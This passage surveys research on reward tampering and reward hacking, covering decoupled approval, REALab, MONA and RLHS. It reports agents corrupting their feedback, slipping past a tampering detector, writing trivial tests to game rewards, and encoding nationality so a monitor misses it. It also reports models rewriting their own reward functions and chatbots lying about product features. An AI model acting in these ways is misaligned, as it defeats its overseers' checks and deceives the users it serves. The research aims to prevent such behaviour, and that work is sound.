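*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) applies shared noise to agents that answer questions by searching a fixed copy of Wikipedia. Its method, TWICE, reruns an episode with one decision changed and the later noise kept the same. It labels each noise value by turn, line and position in the line, so the two runs stay aligned even if one contains a longer query. The average correlation between outcomes was 0.29 with a single seed per episode and 0.57 with the labels.

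The researchers compared TWICE with GRPO, which gives every token in an episode the same credit, with VinePPO, and with *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a method that tries an alternative action with independent luck. They estimated the true effects of 1,036 decisions from 128 runs each, and counted how often each method gave the wrong sign when the effect was at least 0.05. The results for a 3-billion-parameter model were:

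| Method | Text generated, relative to GRPO | Credit with the wrong sign | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.0 | 31.8% | 37.4% |
| Counterfactual Rollout Replay | 1.7 | 21.7% | 40.3% |
| VinePPO | 3.2 | 18.6% | 40.8% |
| TWICE | 1.7 | 6.9% | 42.7% |

An update took 152 seconds with TWICE and 262 with VinePPO. Doubling the number of ordinary GRPO episodes added only 0.7 points of accuracy.

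The measured correlation was 0.57, well below the 0.95 in the worked example. At 0.57, the example would need 1,376 pairs instead of 160. The correlation was 0.72 for decisions with effects below 0.05 and 0.21 for those with effects above 0.4, so sharing noise helps most with small effects, which are the hardest to detect.

For tasks that end in success or failure, the saving can grow as the effect shrinks. In the best case, the two runs in a pair differ only when the decision changes the outcome, and always in the same direction. With an effect of 0.05, 5% of pairs then differ by 1 and the rest tie, so the variance is about 0.05 and about 80 pairs are enough. Independent runs with success rates near 50% would need 800 pairs. Halving the effect raises these numbers to about 160 and 3,200. TWICE did not reach the best case, because 7% of its training pairs differed in the wrong direction,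 although 71% tied.

Long continuations weaken the coupling. Surio and colleagues prove that if the two runs' token probabilities differ by at most ε in total variation at each of L positions, the continuations are identical with probability at least ((1 − ε)/(1 + ε))^L. For ε = 0.001, that lower bound is 82% over 100 tokens but only 14% over 1,000.

### What cannot be reset

All these comparisons require two runs from the same starting point. Foerster and colleagues note that researchers can set many simple games to any state and replay them exactly, but they can't do this with StarCraft or the real world, which is one reason COMA relies on a critic. Kazemnejad and colleagues describe resets to intermediate states as rare even among artificial environments.

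Software agents can often work in a copy of their environment. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* copies a programming environment at selected steps and tries other actions from there. With the same total running time, it scored 5.0 percentage points higher than ordinary GRPO on a standard test of fixing software bugs. The approach depends on being able to restore the environment reliably and replay it without too much compute. The tests in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) ran on disposable local services.

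A live website is harder to restore because other customers may buy the last ticket, the owner may change the page, and an outside agent can't make the site reuse its random numbers. A designer can store the site's replies, but a new action may lead to a request that has no stored reply. When Surio and colleagues randomly replaced search results to imitate an unreliable tool, the correlation fell from 0.57 to 0.36. The estimates remained unbiased but would need about 50% more pairs for the same precision.

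People remember what they have read, so designers can't show a user an article, record the effect and then restore the user's earlier opinions. Other actions can't be undone either, such as sending an email, making a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. In these cases, designers can't try two actions from the same real situation and compare the results.

A designer can still run a randomised experiment on different users. With the figures above, this requires 3,200 users in each group, or fewer if the designer matches similar users or adjusts for their past behaviour. A correlation of 0.5 between matched users would halve the number. A large website has enough users for this, but the experiment estimates only the average difference, not a nested counterfactual. It would also expose thousands of people to the action under test, which is hard to justify if the action might manipulate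 them.

The limits therefore depend on what the delicate state is. A designer can copy and restart a reward function's code along with its test environment, but can't do this with a user's opinions and would have to simulate the user instead.

#### Simulated people

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) simulate users in *CollabLLM* because they consider repeated conversations with real people during training "costly and impractical". They prompt GPT-4o-mini to play a user with a particular goal. For each possible reply from the assistant, they simulate three continuations of up to two further turns and score the resulting conversations. The trained assistant, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, did 18.5% better than the best untrained version on three sets of simulated tasks. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time spent by 10.4%.

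Three continuations for each reply are enough to detect only large differences. If scores have a standard deviation of 1, the estimated difference between two replies' mean scores has a standard error of 0.82. The user study tested the trained assistant and did not check the simulated effect of any individual reply. Two turns are also too few to show a lasting change in someone's opinions.

Other systems predict the hypothetical outcome without simulating it. *TRACER* (2026) trains agents to decide how much of each tool's output to keep, using a learned model to predict what would have happened if the agent had kept everything from one tool. *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a 2026 survey of such methods, recommends describing their results as relative to the model unless researchers have calibrated them against real restored states. Saving computation is another reason to predict outcomes. *Reinforcement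 Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that, for a method that replaces or removes individual messages between agents, estimation takes more computation as the record gets longer and the number of messages grows.

### Cancelling systematic errors

Subtracting one simulated return from another can remove a shared bias as well as shared luck. Suppose a simulator underestimates every return by 4. An action really earns 50, and the default would have earned 49, so the true effect is 1. Comparing the real 50 with the simulated 45 for the default gives an effect of 5. If the designer simulates the action as well, its return is 46, and the difference is the correct 1. Comparing two simulated returns can therefore be more accurate than comparing a real return with a simulated one.

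*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to measure how a property of a text affects its score from a reward model, a network that scores text, often to train a language model. To measure the effect of a positive tone, for example, one could ask a language model to make a positive text negative and see how the score changes. But the language model also makes changes nobody requested, such as correcting spelling. RATE therefore has it rewrite the text twice, first reversing the property and then restoring it, and compares the scores of the two rewritten versions. Both versions contain unrequested changes, so the effects of those changes should cancel.

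The researchers tested this with a property that should hardly matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that did. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing these two versions suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. Across the dataset, this double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero as the researchers added more errors, while the other estimates became increasingly wrong. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

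Reber and colleagues prove that the errors cancel under two conditions. First, the unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. If the rewriter adds polish worth 0.5 points when it makes a text positive, but none when it makes one negative, the estimate will be wrong by 0.5. Second, the reward must be the sum of one part that depends on the property and another that depends on the unwanted changes. If the same polish is worth 0.5 points in a positive text and 0.2 in a negative one, an error of 0.3 remains. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since errors can also cancel by coincidence.

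The corresponding condition for a simulator is that its error is the same for both actions. This is plausible for two ordinary news articles, but much less so when one action is the default and the other is a new way of manipulating users that is missing from the training data. Sharing random numbers doesn't correct this kind of error and only reduces the number of runs needed to arrive at the same wrong difference.

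## What does decoupled approval cost, and when is it biased?

Decoupled approval needs no simulator, because the agent acts in its real environment while a supervisor rates a separate query action. This makes it much easier to set up than methods that simulate a hypothetical world. But designers have to make a strong assumption about how tampering changes ratings, and they need a supervisor who can judge actions without seeing the results.

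### Ratings that the agent can corrupt

Uesato and colleagues work with the *corrupt feedback Markov decision process*, a setting from *REALab* (2020), which also describes a test platform of that name. Each step goes as follows:

1. In state s, the agent takes an action *a* and sends the supervisor a query k.
2. The environment moves to a new state s′, which depends on *a*.
3. The supervisor's true feedback on the query is δ(s, k).
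4. The agent receives a possibly corrupted version, which can depend on s′, the query and the true feedback.

In decoupled approval, the query is an action, and the approval δ is higher for actions the supervisor prefers. Because approval already accounts for long-term consequences, training is myopic.

No algorithm can learn under every kind of corruption. If the agent always received the same number whatever the supervisor thought, the ratings would contain no information. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption is *additive and query-independent*:

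observed rating = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

The earlier button that inflates all ratings fits this assumption if it adds the same amount to each.

### Why the corruption cancels

The policy-gradient version changes one line of the usual algorithm. The agent samples *a* and k independently from the same policy, carries out *a*, and changes its parameters in proportion to

observed rating × g(k)

where g(k) is the gradient of the log-probability of k, the direction that makes k more likely. Ordinary training from approval, which we can call *coupled*, always uses k = *a*.

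The proof that tampering doesn't affect the expected update is short:

1. The expected update is the average of δ(s, k) × g(k) plus the average of c(s′) × g(k).
2. The new state s′ depends on *a* but not on k, and the two are independent. The average of c(s′) × g(k) is therefore the average of c(s′) times the average of g(k).
3. The average of g(k) is zero because probabilities sum to 1.
4. Only the average of δ(s, k) × g(k) remains, which is the expected update in a world without tampering.

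Coupled training fails at step 2, because the action that changes s′ is also the action that receives the rating.

Uesato and colleagues compare decoupled approval to a safer but impractical method, in which a supervisor rates every proposed action before the agent carries it out. An action can't corrupt a rating that already exists, but the agent would have to wait for the supervisor at every step. With decoupled approval, the supervisor can rate queries later. It adds little computation, since the agent only has to sample from its policy twice.

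The result applies to the expected update in each state. Like ordinary policy gradients, it does not guarantee that a neural network will reach the best policy. The cancellation is only approximate in PPO, the algorithm used in the main experiments. PPO drops some contributions to the update depending on whether the rating was better or worse than expected, and a large offset can change which ones it drops.

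### How many samples the noise costs

An unbiased update can still be very noisy. Uesato and colleagues mention that corruption adds noise but don't work out how much, so the example and the remedies below are not from their paper.

Suppose the policy chooses between an honest action and a tampering action with equal probability. The true approval is 1 for the honest action and 0 for tampering, but taking the tampering action adds 100 to whatever rating the agent receives. The policy has one parameter, the tampering logit, and raising it makes tampering more likely. At equal probabilities, g is +0.5 for a query about tampering and −0.5 for a query about the honest action. The four combinations are equally likely:

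| Action taken | Query | Observed rating | Contribution to the tampering logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper | Tamper | 100 | +50 |
| Tamper | Honest | 101 | −50.5 |
| Honest | Tamper | 0 | 0 |
| Honest | Honest | 1 | −0.5 |

The average is −0.25, so training makes tampering less likely, as it should. Coupled training uses only the top and bottom rows and gives an average of +24.75, which makes tampering more likely.

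The decoupled contributions have a standard deviation of about 35.5, or 142 times the signal, so it takes about 20,000 samples to bring the standard error down to the size of the signal. Without any corruption, the standard deviation would be 0.25 and a single sample would be enough. The number of samples grows with the square of the bonus, so a bonus of 1,000 would take about 2 million. If the policy tampers only 1% of the time, both the noise and the signal are smaller, and the same relative accuracy still takes about 10,000 samples.

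A bonus 100 times the size of the honest approval seems plausible, since agents that learned to tamper in the REALab experiments had returns roughly 300 times larger than normal.

#### Removing the noise

Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a *baseline*, a prediction of the average rating in the current state. In the example, this baseline is 50.5, and subtracting it only reduces the number of samples needed to 10,000. The baseline can't remove most of the noise because it doesn't account for whether the agent has just tampered.

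A baseline that depends on the next state can remove this noise. The next state is independent of the query, so by the same argument as in the proof, subtracting any function of s′ leaves the expected update unchanged. The average rating is 100.5 after tampering and 0.5 after the honest action. Subtracting these averages makes all four combinations of action taken and action queried contribute exactly −0.25, which eliminates the noise. In coupled training, this would also remove the signal, because the next state reveals which action the rating is about.

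In practice, the designer would have to learn the baseline from earlier ratings, and the baseline would only work for tampering that is visible in the next state. A newly discovered form of tampering would add noise until the baseline was refitted to ratings that reflect it, but errors in a baseline fitted to earlier data would not bias the update.

Alternatively, the supervisor can rate two independent queries after each action. Both ratings contain the same offset, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. This works even if the tampering is invisible, but it doubles the number of ratings per step.

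### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Q-learning, which usually chooses the action with the highest estimated value, can still be biased when the two actions are sampled independently. The query and the action taken are independent at any given moment, but the policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the agent is likely both to tamper and to query a tampering action, so queries about tampering tend to coincide with inflated ratings.

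For example, suppose tampering adds 10 to every rating and the true approvals are again 1 and 0. The policy tampers 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second half. The average ratings are as follows:

| Query | First half | Second half | Average over all queries | Average with correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 5 |
| Honest | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 6 |

The honest action has the higher average in each half, but tampering appears much better overall because most queries about it come from the first half. The policy confounds the comparison because it affects both the query and the corruption.

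Uesato and colleagues correct this by dividing the size of each update by the probability of the query, a form of importance weighting. Each half of training then counts equally for both actions, and the corrected averages differ by 1, the true difference in approval. They prove that this version converges to the right ranking of actions when the algorithm can store a separate value for every state and action.

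On a small problem with the same approvals and the same bonus of 10, starting from random values, the estimates favoured the honest action on more than 80% of steps in 98 of 100 runs with the correction, 15 without it, and none with coupled training. The drawback of the correction is that an unlikely query causes a large update. The algorithm limits these updates by giving every action a minimum probability of being the query, so the supervisor has to keep rating some actions that the agent would almost never take.

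### The REALab experiment

REALab places the feedback mechanism inside a simulated 3D world. The agent receives its feedback from a *register*, a pair of blocks whose distance apart represents a number. The agent can push or throw the blocks. Moving one corrupts the feedback for the next step, and moving the other corrupts it for the rest of the episode.

In the main task, Unlock Door, the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 is behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

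| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Coupled approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled Q-learning, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Coupled approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on the true reward | 6% | 14.8 |

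The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than an agent trained on the true reward. That second agent had nothing to gain from tampering and presumably disturbed the blocks by accident. Decoupling removes the agent's reason to tamper, but the agent does not learn to avoid tampering.

Most of the improvement over standard training came from myopic training on approval. Coupled agents did not seek out registers, but they tampered when they came across one while collecting apples. Decoupling reduced tampering further, from 18% to 6%. The experiment used only two random seeds per method (three for standard training), but tampering rates for the approval-trained agents varied by less than 3 percentage points between seeds. The difference in return (13.4 versus 13.7) is too small to mean much.

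The supervisor in these experiments was a neural network taken from the agent trained on the true reward. Its approval of an action was the action's predicted return minus the average predicted return over all actions. The experiments therefore test what happens when approval is accurate and covers every action. However, a designer who already had such a network could use it to control the agent.

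In a second task, Seek-Avoid, the researchers trained the approving network to disapprove of tampering. Standard training still led to tampering in 68% of episodes, but every approval-based agent, with or without decoupling, tampered in 3% or fewer. Decoupling seems to matter most when the supervisor doesn't recognise tampering as bad.

Uesato and colleagues also tried penalising tampering directly. They trained a detector on labelled examples, and it caught every episode in which a separate agent tampered. But an agent trained with the penalty learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Unlike the detector, decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising each form of tampering.

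### Corruption that depends on the query

The guarantee assumes that the offset is the same for every query. Uesato and colleagues say this is too strong an assumption for many real situations, and that REALab may not satisfy it either. The consequences depend on the type of corruption. In the table below, p is the probability that the agent tampers in a given state, and the right-hand column comes from averaging over steps with and without tampering.

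| Effect of tampering on the rating | Effect on the expected decoupled update |
|---|---|
| Adds the same amount for every query | None, but more noise |
| Replaces every rating with the same number | Multiplies it by 1 − p |
| Reverses the sign of every rating | Multiplies it by 1 − 2p |
| Adds a bonus only for queries about tampering | Can favour tampering |

Replacing every rating with a constant only slows learning. A limited rating scale can also slow learning. If tampering adds three stars on a five-star scale, actions that deserve two and four stars both get five. Reversed ratings are more dangerous, because once the agent tampers more than half the time, training favours whatever the supervisor dislikes.

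The last row describes what Uesato and colleagues call *self-aggrandising actions*, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. Suppose tampering adds 100 to the ratings of tampering queries only. If the agent tampers with probability p, tampering queries have an average rating of 100p, while honest queries have a rating of 1. Training therefore reduces tampering if p is below 1% and increases it if p is above 1%. Coupled training would increase tampering from any starting point, so decoupling still helps, but only if tampering starts out rare enough. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a guarantee of this kind is possible but do not prove one.

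Language models might start below such a threshold. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), Denison and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on increasingly exploitable tasks rewrote their own reward functions in new environments, but in less than 1% of cases. Further training against this behaviour did not eliminate it. The threshold also falls as the bonus grows, to 0.1% for a bonus of 1,000. If a tampering action and a tampering query coincided by chance just once, the resulting update could be large enough to push a model over the threshold.

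Changes in people's preferences are often self-aggrandising. Suppose a news reader would rate sport articles at 0.6 and politics articles at 0.4, but seeing a politics article raises their politics rating by 0.5. If the recommender shows politics more than 40% of the time, politics gets the higher average rating and training pushes the recommender towards showing nothing else. Making a user rate everything more generously would fit the assumption, but making them fonder of particular content would not. This is a serious limitation, because influence on users' tastes is one of the main problems that counterfactual rewards are meant to solve.

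### What the supervisor has to provide

REALab agents trained for about 100 million steps, with one query per step. At ten seconds per rating, a person would need about 278,000 hours, or roughly 140 years of full-time work, to rate them all. Uesato and colleagues did not try to reduce the number of ratings, and many of their agents stopped improving much earlier. They also cite approval-based methods that learned the Atari game Bowling and simple Minecraft levels from less than 15 minutes of human feedback. Designers could train a network to imitate the supervisor, so that each further rating takes almost no effort, but the agent may then learn to exploit the network's mistakes.

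Decoupling makes a rating harder to give when the query is about an action the agent didn't take, because the supervisor has to imagine what would have followed. With ten equally likely actions, this happens in 90% of queries. The share falls as the policy becomes more predictable. If the policy chooses one action 99% of the time, the queried action differs from the one taken only about 2% of the time.

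The remaining matches can introduce their own bias. If the supervisor sees that an action has worked and therefore rates it higher, the rating depends on whether the query matched the action. Hiding the outcome of every action would prevent this, but would also make the ratings less accurate.

Approval should also change as the agent learns. Suppose a shortcut is worth 10 to an agent that handles the next steps perfectly, and a longer route is worth 6. If the current agent fails half the time after taking the shortcut, and failure is worth nothing, the shortcut is worth only 5 and the supervisor should prefer the longer route. Once the agent improves enough, the supervisor should prefer the shortcut. The approval in REALab approximated the value of each action followed by the best possible behaviour, so it would favour the shortcut from the start. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that approval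 should ideally reflect the current policy, but add that people may find such ratings unnatural to give. Old ratings would also go out of date, so they would be harder to reuse.

Larger actions would reduce the number of ratings. A supervisor can also judge "go to the door" more easily than a small movement of a robot's joint. But a single large action can contain an entire tampering sequence, so a myopic agent could gain from tampering without planning ahead. This makes decoupling more important.

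### When the judge reads the model's own answer

Training a language model usually involves showing its answer to a judge, which may be a person, a reward model or another language model. Decoupled approval would sample two answers, send one to the user and have the judge rate the other. This protects against changes that the answer sent to the user makes to the judge or the scoring system, but not against a rated answer that misleads the judge, for example by sounding authoritative or including a hidden instruction to give full marks. In the earlier two-action example, a misleading answer would get 100 whenever the judge rated it, and the expected update would be +24.75, the same as in coupled training.

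The influence can also build up through the training data. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to respond to certain prompts with either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a worse answer that did not. GPT-4.1 then ranked the model's answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a reward model learned from the rankings. When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79% of the time, but the reward model gave the higher score to the one with "AI" in 77% of such pairs, because the word was correlated with quality in its training data. Training on this reward raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to 100%.

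Decoupling would not have prevented this, because a second answer sampled from the same model has the same link between quality and the word. When the researchers removed the link, the bias did not grow. They had created it deliberately, so the experiment shows that such amplification is possible but not how often it happens. Several existing methods for making this kind of training more robust failed to solve the problem without lowering answer quality.

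Decoupling is better suited to agents that act on files or other systems. Suppose an agent edits a scoring script so that every score goes up by the same amount. If a judge rates a different command (the query) from the one the agent ran, the edit doesn't specifically reward commands that edit the script. But designers usually score coding agents by running their code, and running the query would turn it into an action that could tamper with its own test. The judge would therefore have to predict whether the code works by reading it. The agent would also have to write two commands every turn, roughly doubling the text it generates.

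No research from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used or tested decoupled approval. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, lists decoupled feedback as a direction worth exploring but cites only the 2020 paper on it. Researchers have tried other remedies for unreliable judges. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* describes training in which a second model argues as strongly as possible against the first model's solution before a language model judges it.

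The closest recent test is in *MONA*, where Farquhar and colleagues approved each action according to the return a frozen model achieved by finishing the episode, which they describe as conceptually related to decoupled approval. The agent learned to pass the frozen model information that it was not supposed to use, and reward hacking returned. This shows that separating the agent from its evaluator is not enough if the approval still depends on what the action causes. It did not test independent sampling, because the frozen model's results depended on the action being evaluated.

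## What is lost when evaluators judge actions without seeing the results?

Decoupled approval rates an action that the agent samples separately from the one it takes. In *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", the overseer rates the action the agent takes, based on a forecast of how useful it will be. Training optimizes only one step at a time, so the agent gains nothing by setting up a hack that would increase its reward later. However, its foresight has to come from the overseer, who can be wrong or misled.

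In state s, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* that maximises

r(s, a) + the expected sum of all later rewards

where r is the immediate reward. Farquhar and colleagues replace the later rewards with the overseer's forecast:

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

They then use the path test for instrumental control incentives to compare the two objectives. For an ordinary agent, a path runs from the action through every later state to a later reward, so the agent can have an incentive to control all of them. In *MONA*, the action affects the next state, which affects the immediate reward and the approval. The agent can have an incentive to control those three variables, but not any later state or reward, because no path leads from later states or rewards to the objective. This result describes the objective, not what the agent learns, and Krueger and colleagues' experiments showed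 that a myopically trained agent may still learn to invest in future rewards.

### The overseer's share of the work

*MONA* is easy to add to existing training. Farquhar and colleagues cut each recorded episode into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward and run a standard policy-gradient algorithm. The designer doesn't have to simulate a default policy, and the algorithm doesn't have to work out which of many earlier actions led to a late reward.

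An overseer who doesn't see the results of an action has to predict them. If approval equals the expected return from the next state onwards under the best possible policy, *MONA* finds an optimal policy. But an overseer who could calculate this would already have solved the task. A second result is more useful in practice. If approval equals the return that an expert would go on to earn, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Both results apply to the reward the agent observes, which may not match what the designer wants.

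We can also work out how much inaccurate forecasts could cost:

1. Suppose each forecast of the best achievable future return is wrong by at most ε.
2. The agent picks the action that looks best. The forecast may overrate that action by ε and underrate the truly best one by ε, so each choice gives up at most 2ε.
3. The total loss is the sum of what each choice gives up, which is at most 2εH over H steps.

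With ε = 0.05 and 100 steps, the agent could lose up to 10. This limit grows with H, whereas the simulation lemma's limit initially grows with H². But ε is the error in forecasting everything that follows an action, which is usually much harder to keep small than the error in predicting one step.

### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues tested *MONA* on three tasks that they designed to make multi-step reward hacking possible and easy to see. In each task, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning received the same feedback but differed in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

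In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. The reward for the code depended mainly on the share of the agent's own tests that the code passed. With ordinary training, the agent learned to write trivial tests. On a list-sorting problem, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. *MONA* training gave the agent no incentive to make its tests easy, and its code sorted the list. Over ten training runs per method, the *MONA* agents earned less of the observed reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

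The second task was to review loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. The same model summarised each application and then used only that summary to decide whether to accept it. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality. The data were synthetic, and the "correct" decision matched the applicant's cash flow 70% of the time and their nationality 100% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a model that ignored nationality could earn an average reward of at most 0.4.

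The ordinary agent scored almost perfectly, and the monitor hardly ever objected. The agent had learned to describe the finances of English applicants, who should be rejected according to the data, more negatively than those of Welsh applicants. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the agent's reward fell sharply. The *MONA* agent scored about 0.4, and the same change had little effect on its reward. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalising them, and the ordinary agent still encoded nationality in its descriptions of finances. The researchers think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training, so the monitor did not cause it to hide the information.

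The third task, Camera Dropbox, takes place on a 4×4 grid with two boxes and a hole. Each box pushed into the hole adds 1 to the reward, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. The designers want one box in the hole, but an agent can block the camera with one box and then push in both. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated the results from data the original team released. Agents trained with PPO hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases and did the intended task in 7.7% with ordinary training, compared with 0% and 99.9% with *MONA*.

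*MONA* might have succeeded here only because the agent never came across the hack. To check, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the agent unlearned the behaviour. But the approval in this task came from an exact calculation for a policy that already did the task as intended, so the experiment shows what *MONA* can achieve with perfect forecasts but not how to obtain them.

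### How noisy can the forecasts be?

The forecasts in the two language-model tasks were far from perfect, since one ignored test coverage and the other considered only nationality. For Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied forecast quality by adding random noise to the approval. As the noise increased, the fully myopic agent did the intended task less reliably. The researchers could compensate for poor forecasts by letting the agent optimise over several steps, so there was no single noise level at which *MONA* stopped working. Even with a lot of noise, some horizons gave strong performance without hacking.

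The size of the rewards helps explain why noise hurts a one-step agent. Moving towards a box instead of away from it typically saves two steps, worth only 0.02 in reward. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 for each state, the better of two such moves gets the higher approval about 92% of the time. At 0.9, the highest level the researchers single out, this falls to 51%. An agent with a longer horizon can rely on the reward of 1 for pushing a box in, which is large enough to stand out from the noise.

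A longer horizon also lets the agent plan the hack. In a variant of the task where the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera, longer horizons were still safe when the hack took more steps. A designer who doesn't know the hack can't know how many steps it takes, and so would have to guess conservatively. Shortening the horizon doesn't always make an agent safer or less capable. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the path that looks better over two steps leads to a lower total.

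When the approval was removed, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but it avoided hacking better than it did with the noisiest approval. Very poor forecasts can therefore lead to more hacking than no forecasts.

### Letting the overseer check the outcome

An obvious way to improve the forecasts is to base them on what actually happens. The earlier test with a frozen model, which brought reward hacking back, did this in the loan task. The agent again hid the applicant's nationality in the tone of its summary, this time for the frozen model to pick up. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to produce approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

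| Source of approval | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can only learn steps in plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be to the agent | The agent can only learn plans whose value the overseer can see |
| A prediction market or research team makes the forecast | The forecasters may foresee a successful hack and rate it highly |
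| The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality | The agent can nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | The agent can use any hack that works in the simulator |
| The agent finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. The third could take a lot of effort without being safer. In the loan task, for example, traders in a prediction market might spot the hidden nationality and correctly predict a high reward, which would encourage the hack without the overseer noticing it.

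In an online discussion of the method, Farquhar and colleagues suggest that, as a limited exception, the overseer of an agent that uses a computer could see the screen that appears immediately after an action. This would prevent some simple mistakes and seems safe to them. A commenter objected that training might still produce actions that look good to the judge but achieve nothing. The reply was that an overseer can correct many errors at the next step. If the task is to book a table and the overseer wrongly approves a click on the restaurant's menu, they can approve going back. The resulting agent would be somewhat inefficient but not useless. This reply works only for actions that the agent can undo, so it does not cover a payment to the wrong account.

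### Good strategies that nobody understands

*MONA* also prevents the agent from learning good plans if the overseer can't see why they are good. The paper's example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first took it for a blunder and only later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer judging the move in advance would probably have rated it low. In Go, the rules define winning exactly, so a designer can safely reward the outcome. When the reward is unreliable, the overseer may not be able to tell whether a baffling move is a brilliant plan or a hack.

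One-step hacks also remain possible. In the programming task, the agent sometimes wrote code that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer. This did not raise its overall reward, because the reward penalized long code. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such hacks are easier to detect than long plans, provided that each step is small enough to evaluate. For these reasons, they intended *MONA* for much more capable systems and did not recommend it for those of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still find and fix.

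For some tasks, little capability is lost. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained models to improve a program over several turns, using an approach adapted from *Multi-Turn Code Generation Through Single-Step Rewards* (2025). A reference model first produced complete attempts of up to three turns. The model in training then received part of an attempt, wrote only the next program, and earned the share of hidden tests that this program passed. Nothing that happened later affected its reward. After training, two 8-billion-parameter models solved 31.7% and 38.5% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench, up 9.0 and 6.2 percentage points. They at least matched models trained with two methods that optimise over all the turns. They also kept improving when given more turns than in training.

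Ignoring later rewards does little harm here because the model can replace a bad program at the next turn. Chen and colleagues call such tasks "one-step recoverable", which means that one bad action can lower the best achievable total by at most 1, the largest reward for a single turn. By contrast, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file can't recover it. *COBALT* also rewards each program for its actual test results, so it measures what a model loses by ignoring later rewards, but not what it loses when the evaluator judges without seeing results.

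### When the forecast is the problem

Developers commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings of the chatbot's replies. This resembles *MONA*, because the rater usually judges a reply before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such ratings can reward deception. If a rating depends on what the user expects to happen, a chatbot can raise it by making the user too optimistic.

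The researchers tested this with a simulated shop. A customer needs a product with a particular feature and must ask the chatbot which of three products has it. Only the chatbot can see the list of features. The customer's "true utility" is 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without the feature. For buying a product with the feature, it is the lowest price among such products divided by the price paid. A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and compared pairs of conversations. They used 10,000 comparisons to train each chatbot.

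In ordinary RLHF, the simulated customer compared the conversations before learning whether the purchase was any good. In the alternative, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS), the customer first found out whether the product had the required feature. For Llama 2 7B trained with PPO, the results were:

| Feedback | Satisfaction, from −1 to 1 | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
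| After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |

The chatbot trained on immediate feedback claimed that products had features they lacked. Customers were happy with its answers but then bought the wrong products. The researchers found the same pattern in restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

They also tested Llama 3 8B chatbots, trained with a different algorithm, on 200 people. Satisfaction straight after the conversation was almost the same, at 3.74 out of 5 with RLHF and 3.69 with RLHS. Once people learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the RLHF chatbot's rating fell to 2.65, while the RLHS chatbot's barely changed, at 3.71. True utility was −0.16 with RLHF and 0.43 with RLHS, and 64% of people regretted their purchase with RLHF, compared with 23% with RLHS. The participants worked with assigned requirements and didn't spend their own money, but the study shows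 that the deception worked on real people.

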